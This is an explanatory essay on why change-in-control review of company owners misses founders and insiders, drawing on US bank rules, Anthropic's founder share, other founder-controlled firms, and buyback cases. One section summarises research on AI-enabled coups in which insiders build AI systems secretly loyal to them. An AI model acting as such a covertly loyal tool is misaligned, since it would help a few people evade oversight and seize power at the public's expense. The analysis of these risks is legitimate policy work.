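# Why change-in-control review misses control gained by founders and insiders

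## What is change-in-control review, and what sets it off?

Change-in-control review requires people to notify a regulator, or get its consent, before control of a company passes to them. Governments require it where they think the public has a stake in who the owner is, and banking and broadcasting are long-standing American examples. Control means the power to decide what a company does, whether through votes, choosing the directors, a contract or personal influence. The controller is whoever holds that power, which may be a person, a family, a group, or a body such as a trust. A review usually starts with an acquisition trigger, most often the purchase of shares past a set percentage, but people can gain or tighten control without buying any shares.

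### Shares and votes in a small company

The people who own most of a company do not always control it. Tarn, an invented company, has 100 shares. Its founder, Ines, holds 20 supervoting shares, which carry ten votes each. Everyone else holds ordinary shares, which carry one vote each. Her cofounder Tom has 10, Ruth, who put in most of the money, has 50, and the staff have 20 between them. A cap table is a list like this, showing who owns which securities and what votes and rights they carry.

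| Holder | Shares | Votes | Share of profits | Voting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20 supervoting | 200 | 20% | 71.4% |
| Tom | 10 ordinary | 10 | 10% | 3.6% |
| Ruth | 50 ordinary | 50 | 50% | 17.9% |
| Staff | 20 ordinary | 20 | 20% | 7.1% |

Ruth would collect half of any profit that Tarn paid out, but Ines has 200 votes and the other shareholders have 80 combined. Since shareholders elect the directors and the directors appoint the chief executive, Ines in effect decides who runs Tarn.

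Her control is also hard to weaken. Suppose Tarn sells 20 new ordinary shares to a new investor. This causes dilution, a fall in Ines's percentage holding because the company issued new shares to others. Her share of the profits drops from 20 to 16.7 percent and her voting power from 71.4 to 66.7 percent. Tarn would have to issue 120 new ordinary shares, more than doubling its share count, before she lost her majority of the votes.

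### How US bank regulators review a buyer

US bank law has a detailed version of change-in-control review. Congress passed the Change in Bank Control Act in 1978 and split the work among three agencies. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, covers bank holding companies (companies that control banks) and the state-chartered banks that are its members. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) covers national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers other insured state banks. In its 1979 policy statement *Change in Bank Control*, the Federal Reserve Board undertook to stop transactions likely to do serious harm, and also to "minimize delays and government regulation of private-sector transactions". That second aim helps explain much of the procedure.

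The U.S. Code defines control of a bank more broadly than it defines the trigger for review. Nobody may acquire control of an insured bank through a "purchase, assignment, transfer, pledge, or other disposition of voting stock" without first giving the agency 60 days' written notice. But control includes the power to direct the bank's management or policies, directly or indirectly, as well as the power to vote 25 percent or more of any class of its voting securities. A person who came to direct a bank by contract, or by seating allies on its board, would therefore have control even if no voting stock had changed hands, and it is hard to see what would trigger the notice requirement. The OCC's licensing manual, *Change in Bank Control* (2023), is slightly broader in one place, where it requires a filing from anyone seeking 25 percent of a class or the power to direct management, but elsewhere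 it ties that duty to dispositions of voting stock.

The Federal Reserve sets its percentages in Regulation Y, its rulebook on bank ownership, under *Transactions requiring prior notice* in the Code of Federal Regulations. A purchase that leaves the buyer with 25 percent or more of any class of voting securities counts as acquiring control, and the buyer cannot argue otherwise. The Board adds together the holdings of people acting in concert, which means coordinating how they buy or vote their shares. From 10 percent upward, the Board presumes control if the bank has securities registered under the Securities Exchange Act, as widely held ones generally are, or if nobody else would hold more of that class after the purchase. Other transactions that leave a person below 25 percent do not count as control under the Change in Bank Control Act, which seems to exclude the contract case above.

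The test applies to each class of shares separately. Ruth's 50 shares are 62.5 percent of Tarn's ordinary class. If Tarn were a bank and she had bought in as an outsider, she would have had to give notice, even though she has under 18 percent of all the votes and Ines can outvote her on every question. Tom's 10 shares are 12.5 percent of the class, above the 10 percent line, but because Ruth holds more, the presumption would apply to him only if Tarn had registered securities.

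A buyer who falls under the presumption can either file a notice or rebut the presumption. The OCC generally accepts a rebuttal in which the buyer promises in writing to hold any stake of 10 percent or more purely as an investment, to stay off the board (though it may have one representative there), and to limit its contacts with management to those customary for a shareholder. The buyer also gives management a proxy to vote the shares from 10 percent upward in the same proportions as everyone else's votes. The buyer cannot rebut the presumption once its total investment reaches a third of the bank's equity and includes at least 15 percent of a class of voting shares.

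The notice must cover the buyer's identity, business history over the past five years, pending legal proceedings, any criminal indictment or conviction, assets and liabilities, the source of the money (including borrowed money), and any plan to liquidate the bank, sell its assets or merge it. The buyer must also advertise the proposed purchase in a local newspaper so that the public can comment. The review period starts only when the notice is complete, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transactions requiring prior notice*. The agency can extend the initial 60 days by 30 at its discretion, and then by up to 45 days twice more for specified reasons, such as missing or inaccurate information, for a maximum of 180 days. If the agency does not disapprove the purchase before the review period ends, the buyer may go ahead without its formal approval.

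During those days the agency must investigate the competence, experience, integrity and financial ability of each person behind the purchase, and write a report. The OCC's *Background Investigations* (2025) describes the routine, which includes checks with credit bureaus, the FBI and other regulators, a search of the Treasury's records of suspicious transactions, and usually fingerprints. The OCC may disapprove a filing over a material misstatement or omission, and can rescind an approval if it discovers one later.

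The agency may disapprove the purchase on any of six grounds:

- it would create a monopoly in banking or further an attempt at one;
- it would substantially lessen competition, without a clearly greater benefit to the community;
- the buyer's finances, or the bank's prospects, might endanger the bank or its depositors;
- the competence, experience or integrity of the buyer or the proposed managers makes their control contrary to the interest of depositors or the public;
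- the buyer has not supplied the required information;
- the purchase would harm the federal Deposit Insurance Fund.

The third and fourth together amount to a fit-and-proper test, an official judgment of whether a person has the integrity, competence and finances to control a firm. The OCC gives special weight to past fraud or breach of trust, a role in running a bank or company that failed, and heavy personal debts that might lead the buyer to take money out of the bank. A filer can respond to these concerns, for instance by showing that the conduct has stopped or by committing to raise more capital. A rejected buyer has ten days to request a hearing and, after losing there, ten more to go to a federal appeals court. A buyer who gives no notice risks daily fines, and the agency can ask a court to order a sale of the shares.

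For twelve months after a purchase goes through, the bank must report any new chief executive or director. Ordinary bank supervision continues after that, but change-in-control review covers only the purchase and the year that follows it.

### The other half of bank review

Founders do not buy their bank from anyone, so the Act would miss them. American regulators instead vet them through entry review, when they apply for a charter and for deposit insurance.

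The OCC's *Charters* (2021) describes the review that founders of a national bank go through. The organizing group must have at least five people, and normally all of them serve as the first directors. Their personal histories must reflect "responsibility, honesty, and integrity". The OCC also considers whether the bank will have competent management, enough capital for its business plan and a reasonable expectation of profit. Preliminary approval lets the group raise money and hire, and final approval lets the bank open. The bank must open within 18 months of preliminary approval unless the OCC extends the deadline. The chief executive and other senior officers cannot start work until the OCC has said it does not object to them.

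Deposit insurance brings in the FDIC. Under the U.S. Code, a deposit-taking institution becomes insured only after application, examination and approval, and among the factors that the FDIC's board must weigh is the ["general character and fitness of the management"](#)

 of the institution, a phrase from a neighboring section of the U.S. Code. If a company rather than a person will own the bank, the Federal Reserve has a say as well. Under the U.S. Code's *Acquisition of bank shares or assets*, part of the Bank Holding Company Act, "any action" that causes a company to become a bank's parent is unlawful without the Board's prior approval. That trigger depends on the result and not on a purchase of stock, so it is a good deal harder to slip past. It applies only to companies, however, and an individual like Ines would fall outside it.

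Entry review also has a weakness. It focuses on the people who organize and manage the bank, while the OCC "may" investigate principal shareholders. A large founding shareholder who neither organizes nor manages the bank could therefore get less scrutiny, at the agency's discretion.

Change-in-control review should be paired with entry review. Regulation Y exempts people who have controlled a bank since it opened from giving notice when they acquire more shares. The founders of a new bank have normally been through entry review, so this exemption leaves a smaller gap than it otherwise would. In an industry that copied the acquisition trigger but not the entry review, a founder could control a company for life without any official reviewing whether they should.

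### What an acquisition trigger might miss

Large deals in any industry may also need a premerger filing under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act. Morrison Foerster's *FTC announces updated HSR filing thresholds for 2026* (2026) gives the threshold as holdings above $133.9 million. After filing, the parties must wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. During this wait, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department studies the deal's likely effect on competition, but neither judges whether the buyer is fit to control the company.

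The claim to test is that a rule triggered by acquisition leaves internal shifts unreviewed. An internal shift changes who holds control, or how firmly they hold it, without an outside buyer. The people who gain are insiders, meaning founders, directors, executives and existing large holders. Tarn can illustrate the main routes.

- Ines has had 71 percent of the votes from the beginning. There was never a change of control for anyone to review.
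- Tarn could buy back Ruth's 50 shares. Tom's 10 shares would then be a third of the ordinary class, up from an eighth, although he had bought nothing (Regulation Y does count this as an acquisition, so for banks the claim is already too strong). Issuing new shares to Ines alone would work in a similar way, by diluting everyone else.
- The board could pay an executive in shares, enough of them over the years to amount to control.
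- Tom could sign a contract with Tarn or its shareholders that lets him name directors or veto decisions.
- If Tarn had independent directors or a trust to keep Ines in check, she might replace the directors or amend the trust.
- Ines could merge Tarn with another company that she already controls. She would be on both sides of the deal, and might come out with a firmer grip on a larger company.

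These routes differ in how much they should worry a regulator. The first involves a controller whom nobody examined, with no shift in control, and the last may leave the same person in charge. Treating them as one group makes the claim sound simpler than it is.

### Does anyone approve the owners of AI developers?

As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to require official approval of a company's owners specifically because the company develops AI. Neither half of bank review has a counterpart for AI developers.

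This is easiest to support for the UK. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) describes a framework that has no single AI statute and relies on existing law in areas such as data protection, competition, product safety and online safety. It quotes a government spokesperson who would not assume that this will always be enough. In October, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), ministers tabled a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their platforms. That power is different from the power to decide who may own a company.

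The answer is less certain for the US and the EU because it rests on the apparent lack of any such statute, which is hard to prove. AI bills before Congress could also change the US position. General laws still apply to some buyers. Someone buying a large stake in an AI developer could need to make a premerger filing, and a foreign buyer could face national-security screening.

The nearest thing to an owner review for AI is the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021. Since 2022, buyers have had to notify the government of certain acquisitions in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI (UK government, *Greater certainty for British businesses as National Security Investment rules refined*, 2026). The government can attach conditions to a deal, block it or unwind it, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Upcoming changes to the National Security and Investment Act*. These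 powers are stronger than those in many change-in-control reviews. But only an acquisition triggers the review, so founders who have simply kept their original shares have nothing to notify. The Act also protects only national security, which a dishonest or incompetent owner may not threaten.

The British government also plans to narrow the regime's scope. It intends to exclude off-the-shelf systems that businesses use for standard tasks from the AI category, and to drop the notification requirement for certain internal reorganizations, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). The sector changes need secondary legislation, which Paul Weiss' *UK government confirms changes to NSIA mandatory notification sectors* expected later in 2026. The plan for internal reorganizations is evidence both for and against the claim that review misses control gained by insiders.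 An acquisition-based rule evidently can catch some reshuffles inside a corporate group, or there would be nothing to exempt, but the government has looked at those notifications and decided that it can do without some of them.

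## Who reviews the people who controlled the company from the start?

Once a bank's founders have passed entry review, regulators mostly leave their shareholdings alone. Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation Y, a person who has continuously held the power to vote at least 25 percent of any class of a bank's voting securities since the bank opened can buy more shares without giving notice. If the bank was already open on March 9, 1979, about when the Change in Bank Control Act took effect, the person only needs to have held that power since that date.

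If Tarn were a bank, this exemption would let Ines buy all 50 of Ruth's ordinary shares without notifying anyone, because she has held every supervoting share since the founding. Her voting power would rise from 71.4 to 89.3 percent. Tom has never held a quarter of any class, so he would have to give notice if he bought ten shares from the staff and reached 25 percent of the ordinary class, even though Ines would still have ten times his votes.

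The exemption depends on holding the stake continuously. A founder whose stake falls below 25 percent of every class, perhaps through dilution, seems to lose the exemption and would then have to give notice before reaching 25 percent of any class again.

Regulation Y treats approved buyers similarly. Someone who lawfully acquired control with the Board's approval can normally buy more shares without a new notice, unless the Board or the regional Reserve Bank has told them otherwise in writing. Because the Board sometimes presumes control from 10 percent, a buyer it approved at 12 percent could apparently increase their stake to 40 percent without further approval.

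This seems reasonable for banks. A second notice would mostly repeat the Board's investigation of the same person's integrity and finances, and examiners supervise the bank in the meantime. The 1979 date left a gap, though. Someone who bought 30 percent of a bank in 1975 had neither founded it nor gone through the new Act's review, but could go on buying. That group can only have shrunk since, as its members sold their shares or died.

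### What an acquisition trigger alone would cover

Suppose Congress copied only the bank trigger for AI developers. Anyone acquiring 25 percent of any class of a developer's voting shares would have to give notice. The rule would cover a foreign fund or a rival company buying a large stake, but not anyone who already had control when it took effect.

Many controllers never went through entry review. They include Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Elon Musk at SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) and the seven co-founders who share control of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Another is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26 percent of OpenAI's commercial company but can appoint and remove all of its directors, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

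If Congress also copied the bank exemption, the problem would get worse. Controllers could add to their holdings without notice because they were presumed to have been examined already, even if no official had ever examined them.

### Anthropic's Class F share

Anthropic is the most instructive of these cases, although it only partly fits the phrase "from the start". Its founders have led the company since they left OpenAI in 2020, but they gained a majority of the votes only at its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. Before that, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), common shareholders elected two of the seven directors, holders of voting preferred shares elected one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no financial stake in the company, elected four. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders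 Ahead of IPO* describes how the company then asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for the founders. Shareholders therefore had a say, but no regulator had to judge whether the founders were fit to hold the new power. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, carries the usual notice that no regulator has approved or disapproved the securities.

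The company now has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
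| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Chris Olah and Sam McCandlish. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, noticed that Benjamin Mann is not a member. Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and according to the prospectus people often call him a co-founder, but he has no part in the controlling vote.

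The Class F share votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose, and the founders hold a majority of the votes on those matters. Class T and Class F are both close to what lawyers call a golden share, a special share with decisive power and little or no economic value.

Issuing new shares does not reduce the Class F share's voting power, because its votes are a fixed percentage of the total. If the Class A shares have V votes between them, the Class F share has V × 50.1/49.9, or about 1.004V. For every 1,000 new Class A shares that Anthropic issues, the founders' one share gains about 1,004 votes. Ines would lose her majority at Tarn if the company issued 120 new ordinary shares, but Founder LLC would keep its majority however many shares Anthropic issued. When the listing closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026)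 announced that the public had bought 1,127,000,000 Class A shares, and the founders' 50.1 percent did not change.

A majority of the LLC's members decides how to cast the vote, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Wise pointed out. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. For example, if six members remained and divided three to three over a merger that 70 percent of Class A votes opposed, the Class F votes would also go 70 to 30 against, and the merger would fail. The Class A holders therefore decide a deadlock, though the founders can also vote their own Class A shares.

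A founder can lose their place in the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report. The Class F share goes away once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The count includes "co-founders or their successors", according to the Reuters text, which also mentions a transition period. If the majority rule still applies when three members are left, two people could direct 50.1 percent of the votes.

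### How small a stake could carry the majority?

Lichtenberg reported that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, or about 1.68 billion together. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares at that price. Each founder therefore owns about 1.3 percent of the shares, and the seven together own about 9.3 percent.

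Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, but Lichtenberg reported that a founder could give away 98 percent and still keep a say over the Class F vote.

| | Shares held by the seven | Share of the company | Value at $83 | Votes from Class F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the listing | 1,680 million | 9.3% | $139 billion | 50.1% |
| After giving away 80% | 336 million | 1.9% | $28 billion | 50.1% |
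| After giving away 98% | 34 million | 0.19% | $2.8 billion | 50.1% |

These figures are rough because the valuation and the shareholdings are rounded. The stake is even smaller in the extreme case, where two of the three remaining founders, each with 2 percent of their original shares, would together own about 0.05 percent of the company.

Ordinary supervoting shares would not have let Anthropic's founders keep control after giving away most of their stock. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs just over one-eleventh of all the shares, or 9.1 percent, for a majority. Anthropic's founders would have had a bare majority at the listing, with 50.7 percent of the votes, and giving away 80 percent of their shares would have cut that to about 16 percent. This suggests a fairly innocent purpose for Anthropic's actual design, which lets the founders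 keep their pledge to charity without losing control of the company. But the design also means that their control will hardly depend on how much of Anthropic they own.

### Would the bank rules have caught it?

The bank rules probably would have covered Founder LLC. It received an entire class of voting shares, and Regulation Y counts 25 percent of any class as control. The LLC is also a company, so the Bank Holding Company Act would seem to apply as well. The claim that change-in-control review misses insiders is therefore too strong for the bank rules, at least in this case, although it holds for a weaker rule that covers only purchases of existing shares.

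Once the structure was in place, a weaker rule tied to purchases of Anthropic's stock would also trigger reviews of investors who cannot win a vote, but not of the people who can. An investor who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9 percent of the general votes, so no outsider can buy control of those votes on the stock market. Control can still shift inside the LLC as members leave and are possibly replaced, without anyone buying a share of Anthropic.

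Nasdaq's private listing rules do recognize the founders' position. Anthropic describes itself in its S-1 as a "controlled company" under these rules. That status lets a company skip some requirements for independent directors, so recognizing control here reduces oversight.

### Founders' votes at SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

Founder control is common among the companies that build the most capable AI models, though founders' share of the votes varies. Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent of the votes at Meta through supervoting shares, according to Benzinga. Those shares carry ten votes each. If he held all of them and no others, he would need to own only about 13 percent of the company to have 60 percent of the votes.

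Musk also has significant voting power through more than one class of shares at SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. According to a Reuters article reposted by Ya Libnan, the SpaceX listing concentrated power with Musk, whereas Anthropic's plan would spread it among a group of executives. A reviewing official could examine one man at SpaceX or Meta, but at Anthropic would have to examine seven people and decide whether to treat them as one controller.

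Alphabet, Google's parent company, is closer to Meta. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, while other investors hold shares with one vote or none. Page and Brin control the company without running it day to day, so a regime that vetted only chief executives and directors in their management roles could miss the founders' voting power.

### Are insiders the larger risk?

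In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a strong case for worrying about insiders. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, some of whom may refuse. Davidson and his coauthors argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's work. The leaders of an AI project might build systems secretly loyal to them, or keep for themselves the best capabilities in hacking, weapons development and strategy.

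If that is right, insiders have a large advantage over anyone trying to buy in, because they already have access to the models, staff and computing power. A buyer would need an enormous amount of money, would probably have to disclose a large stake, and might face a national-security or premerger review. At Anthropic or Meta, a buyer could not win a majority of the votes without the founders' cooperation.

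Insiders also make many of the decisions that matter most for safety. Stokel-Walker reported that under OpenAI's safety framework the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though a committee of the Foundation can halt a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, found no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus that would leave such a decision to the board. He called the choice of the trust's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The same could be said of the seven members of Founder LLC. A fit-and-proper test exists to reduce that kind of gamble.

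This argument has two weaknesses. First, it rests mostly on what future AI systems could do, since nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so it gives little sense of how likely one is. Second, even if insiders are the larger risk, a review modeled on the bank rules might not find the dangerous ones. Bank regulators look for fraud, heavy debts and failed companies. A founder with a clean record and plenty of money would pass, whatever they planned to do with a powerful model. A review aimed at this risk would have to consider who inside the company could stop the founder, which is harder to judge than a criminal record.

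### Can founder control protect a mission?

The opposite view is that founders protect a company from its investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. Ordinary shareholders might vote against such decisions or replace the directors who made them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that founder control could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but points out that it leaves decisions about AI safety and acceptable uses to a small group.

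Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was especially capable in cybersecurity. According to the filing, it also chose not to develop image and video generators so that more computing power could go to research and safety. These decisions show that Anthropic's leaders were willing to forgo some revenue. But the company made them before the Class F share existed, so they provide little evidence about whether its leaders needed 50.1 percent of the votes to do so.

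It is also unclear which investors the share protects Anthropic from. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon had 14.6 percent of the stock and Google 13.4 percent after the listing. Those holdings are Class N, so neither company could have outvoted the founders on general matters even without Class F. The share mainly guards against Class A holders, such as large funds, and against Amazon's and Google's stock after a sale to an unaffiliated buyer, when it generally converts into Class A. Suppliers can still apply pressure through their contracts. Zinner noted that these govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent, though he found no sign that a supplier had used those rights to pressure the company.

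Founders with a majority vote can refuse shareholders' demands for faster growth, but they still face pressure from competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely through Class F. But he also reads the filing as evidence that the company will not slow its frontier work alone, and that its core plan is to use AI to improve AI, because it expects to lose to rivals otherwise.

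The mission argument works better against abolishing founder control than against reviewing it. Bank founders go through a background check and then keep their shares. If Anthropic's founders are as well suited to their role as the company believes, a review would be little more than a nuisance to them. The objection that officials might abuse the power to declare a founder unfit is harder to answer, and a founder who disagreed with the government would be most at risk.

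### How founder-controlled companies perform

The best-known evidence concerns dual-class companies, which sell ordinary shares to the public while a small group, usually the founders, keeps shares with more votes. Lichtenberg cited data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all companies that went public that year, 41 percent did, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

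Ritter also found that since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while single-class technology companies have trailed them by 2.4 points. On these figures, founder control has not generally been bad for people who buy shares at the start.

The votes did not necessarily cause the returns. Founders of unusually promising companies can insist on keeping control because investors want to buy in anyway, so better companies may be more likely to have two classes of shares. Three years is also short compared with the decades a founder may keep control. A share price mostly measures what investors gain, whereas a regulator would care about harm to everyone else.

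Meta is an example of how those can diverge, at least for a while. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to the Reuters report, after years of resisting activist shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg had about 60 percent of the votes, so he could defeat any ordinary proposal they made. The other shareholders might also have ignored the problem, but they never had the chance to overrule him.

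## Can someone cross a control threshold without buying a share?

A shareholder's voting power depends partly on how many votes other people have, so it can rise while the shareholder does nothing. Companies change the number of other people's votes fairly often. They buy back shares, convert them from one class to another, or raise money by issuing nonvoting stock.

### How the percentages move

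Suppose a company has 1,000 million shares with one vote each, and its largest holder owns 230 million of them, or 23 percent. The company buys back 80 million shares from other shareholders and cancels them. The holder still has 230 million shares, but now out of 920 million, which is 25 percent. If the company were an American bank, that would be enough to count as control.

The effect depends on who sells. If the holder had sold their proportional 18.4 million of the 80 million shares the company bought back, they would have stayed at 23 percent. Every shareholder who sells nothing sees their percentage rise by the same factor, but a pension fund that goes from 1 to 1.09 percent is no closer to controlling the company.

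More generally, a holder with H of a company's N shares reaches the fraction t once the company has bought back N − H/t shares from others. In this example, the company would have to buy back about 233 million shares to take the holder to 30 percent, and 540 million to take them to half. Buybacks are therefore an expensive way to give someone a majority, but a fairly small one can take a holder past a threshold they were already close to.

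Supervoting shares can shift control much faster because they often turn into ordinary shares when their owner sells them. Suppose a founder has 100 million ten-vote shares, a co-founder has 60 million, and the public has 840 million one-vote shares. If the co-founder sells everything, those 60 million shares drop to one vote each, and the founder's share of the votes rises from 41% to about 53%.

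| Holder | Shares (millions) | Voting power before the sale | Voting power after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 100 | 41.0% | 52.6% |
| Co-founder, then the buyers of those shares | 60 | 24.6% | 3.2% |
| Public | 840 | 34.4% | 44.2% |

The sale removed 540 million of the company's 2,440 million votes. The founder still owns a tenth of the company, but she now has a majority of the votes. The sale also removed the co-founder, the person best placed to stop her, who could previously have outvoted her by joining with the public.

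Issuing new shares, by contrast, usually dilutes the founder. If this company then sold 400 million one-vote shares to raise money, the founder's share of the votes would fall from 52.6 to 43.5 percent. If it sold 400 million non-voting shares instead, she would keep 52.6 percent of the votes, and only her share of the profits would fall, from 10 to 7.1 percent. Strategic investors, such as suppliers who want a close business relationship, may accept non-voting shares. Amazon and Google, for instance, hold them in Anthropic.

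A company can also combine non-voting stock with a buyback, so that only other shareholders lose votes. In the example of the holder with 23 percent, the company sells 80 million non-voting shares to a strategic investor and uses the money to buy 80 million voting shares from the public at the same price. There are still 1,000 million shares, and the holder still has a claim on 23 percent of the profits but now has 25 percent of the votes.

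### The bank rules on buybacks

Change-in-control review of American banks can apply to someone whose stake grows without a purchase. Under Regulation Y in the Code of Federal Regulations, an "acquisition" includes an increase in someone's percentage that results from a redemption of voting securities. A holder whom a buyback carries past 10 or 25 percent may therefore have to file the same notice as a buyer.

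Only the timing is more lenient. A buyer would have to file 60 days beforehand, but a holder who could not reasonably have known about the buyback in advance can file within 90 days after it. The Federal Reserve Board can still disapprove the holding then. This leniency would probably be of little use to insiders, because a chief executive or director who helped plan the buyback knew about it, so the ordinary rule of prior notice should apply to them.

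This part of the rule comes from the regulation's definition. The Change in Bank Control Act refers to a purchase, transfer or other "disposition" of voting stock, and it is at least debatable whether that covers someone who did not trade while others sold. If Congress copied the Act for AI developers but left out the definition, people could gain control this way without review.

Regulation Y does not mention conversions in its definition of an acquisition, but the 90-day rule also covers increases that result from "actions (including the sale of securities) by any third party" whom the holder does not control. That describes the co-founder's sale quite well. Even if the increase counts as an acquisition, the founder in the table would probably not have to file at a bank, because she has held more than a quarter of the ten-vote class since the beginning and the exemption for existing controllers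 would cover her.

The rule is less likely to apply to a sale of non-voting shares, because the sale raises nobody's percentage of a voting class. If the company spent the proceeds on a buyback, the buyback could still require a notice.

### Berkshire Hathaway and Wells Fargo

The best-known test of the redemption rule involved Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, which first invested in the bank Wells Fargo in 1989. Fortune's *Warren Buffett's $24 Billion Stake in Wells Fargo* (2016) reported that the stake grew from 6.5 percent at the end of 2009 to 9.8 percent at the end of 2015. Purchases must explain most of that rise, because Fox Business' *The Real Reason Berkshire Hathaway Sold Wells Fargo Stock* reported that the bank's share count fell by only about 5 percent between 2010 and 2017, from 5.27 billion to just over 5 billion. But the buybacks pushed Berkshire over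 the 10 percent threshold, since its 506 million shares would have been about 9.6 percent of the 2010 total.

Berkshire learned in mid-March 2016 that its stake in Wells Fargo had reached 10.01 percent, including 2.01 million shares that Buffett held himself, according to application papers that Reuters obtained. It had bought no Wells Fargo stock since October 21. The stake dipped to 9.97 percent, then rose above 10 percent again as the bank bought back more shares.

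Berkshire dated its application June 14, about 90 days after it learned of the crossing, so it seems to have used nearly all the time the rule allowed. It asked to keep its stake and buy more, and said it planned no changes to the bank's board or strategy. The Federal Reserve's *Change in Bank Control Notices* (2016) invited public comments until July 12 and named dozens of Berkshire's insurers and pension plans as applicants, along with Buffett, his vice chairman Charles Munger and some of their relatives. Carrier Management (2016) reported that the application included confidential biographical and financial reports on the two men, and fingerprint cards. Berkshire therefore went through much the same process as a buyer would have.

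In the 1990s Berkshire had passed 10 percent of American Express and satisfied the Federal Reserve by promising to be a passive shareholder. Buffett agreed to follow management's guidance when he voted. Its Wells Fargo stake was harder to resolve, apparently because Berkshire did so much business with the bank. Shen (2016) explained in *The Federal Reserve Is Reportedly Investigating Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway* that a bank faces limits on lending to a holder above 10 percent, and Wells Fargo had lent to many Berkshire subsidiaries. Citing a Bloomberg report, Shen wrote that the Federal Reserve was looking into whether those loans had broken the rules.

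After months of talks, Berkshire withdrew its application on April 7, 2017. In a press release quoted in Business Insider's *Warren Buffett is dumping 9 million shares of Wells Fargo*, it said the commitments the Federal Reserve wanted would "materially restrict our commercial activity with Wells Fargo". Instead, it would cut its stake below 10 percent within 60 trading days. In the week beginning April 10, it sold about 7.13 million shares for roughly $384 million and planned to sell another 1.865 million. According to Fortune's *Warren Buffett Dumps Wells Fargo Stock After Sales Scandal Clawbacks* (2017), Berkshire also said it would sell more if further buybacks pushed its stake up again.

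The redemption rule worked here in that a holder who had crossed the line passively had to file, was investigated and ended up below it. It is less clear that this protected anyone. Berkshire sold less than 2 percent of its shares in the bank and remained the largest shareholder, and Buffett had a reputation for leaving managers alone. He is unlikely to have had noticeably more influence over the bank at 10.01 percent than at 9.9.

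The process was also slow. Berkshire kept its shares for more than a year after it first crossed 10 percent. It withdrew its application after ten months, longer than the 180 days that the rules give the agency, although that period starts only when a notice is complete. Meanwhile, in September 2016, a scandal broke over accounts that Wells Fargo had created without its customers' permission. The bank blamed its former chief executive and its former head of community banking most. Ordinary bank supervision is responsible for catching such misconduct, but the scandal shows how little a review of large shareholders can reveal about the people running a company.

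### Larry Ellison's stake in Oracle

Oracle has one class of voting stock, with one vote per share. Its *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2012), the document it sends to shareholders before their annual meeting, listed its founder Larry Ellison with 1,143.9 million shares in September 2012, or 23.5 percent. Oracle (2025) listed him with 1,158.2 million in September 2025, or 40.6 percent. The number of shares he held had grown by just over 1 percent, while his percentage had grown by nearly three-quarters.

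Buybacks explain almost all of the difference. Ellison's 2025 holding would have been about 23.8 percent of the 2012 share count, so only about 0.3 of the 17.1 percentage points come from his owning more shares. Oracle's share count fell from 4,336 million in June 2015 (*Annual Report*, 2015) to 2,809 million ten years later (*Fiscal Year 2025 Form 10-K Annual Report*, 2025). The comparison of his holdings slightly understates the shares he gained, because the 2012 figure included 38.7 million shares he could get by exercising stock options but did not yet own. Without the options, his holding grew by about 53 million shares, probably through pay, which is an increase of less than 5 percent in 13 years.

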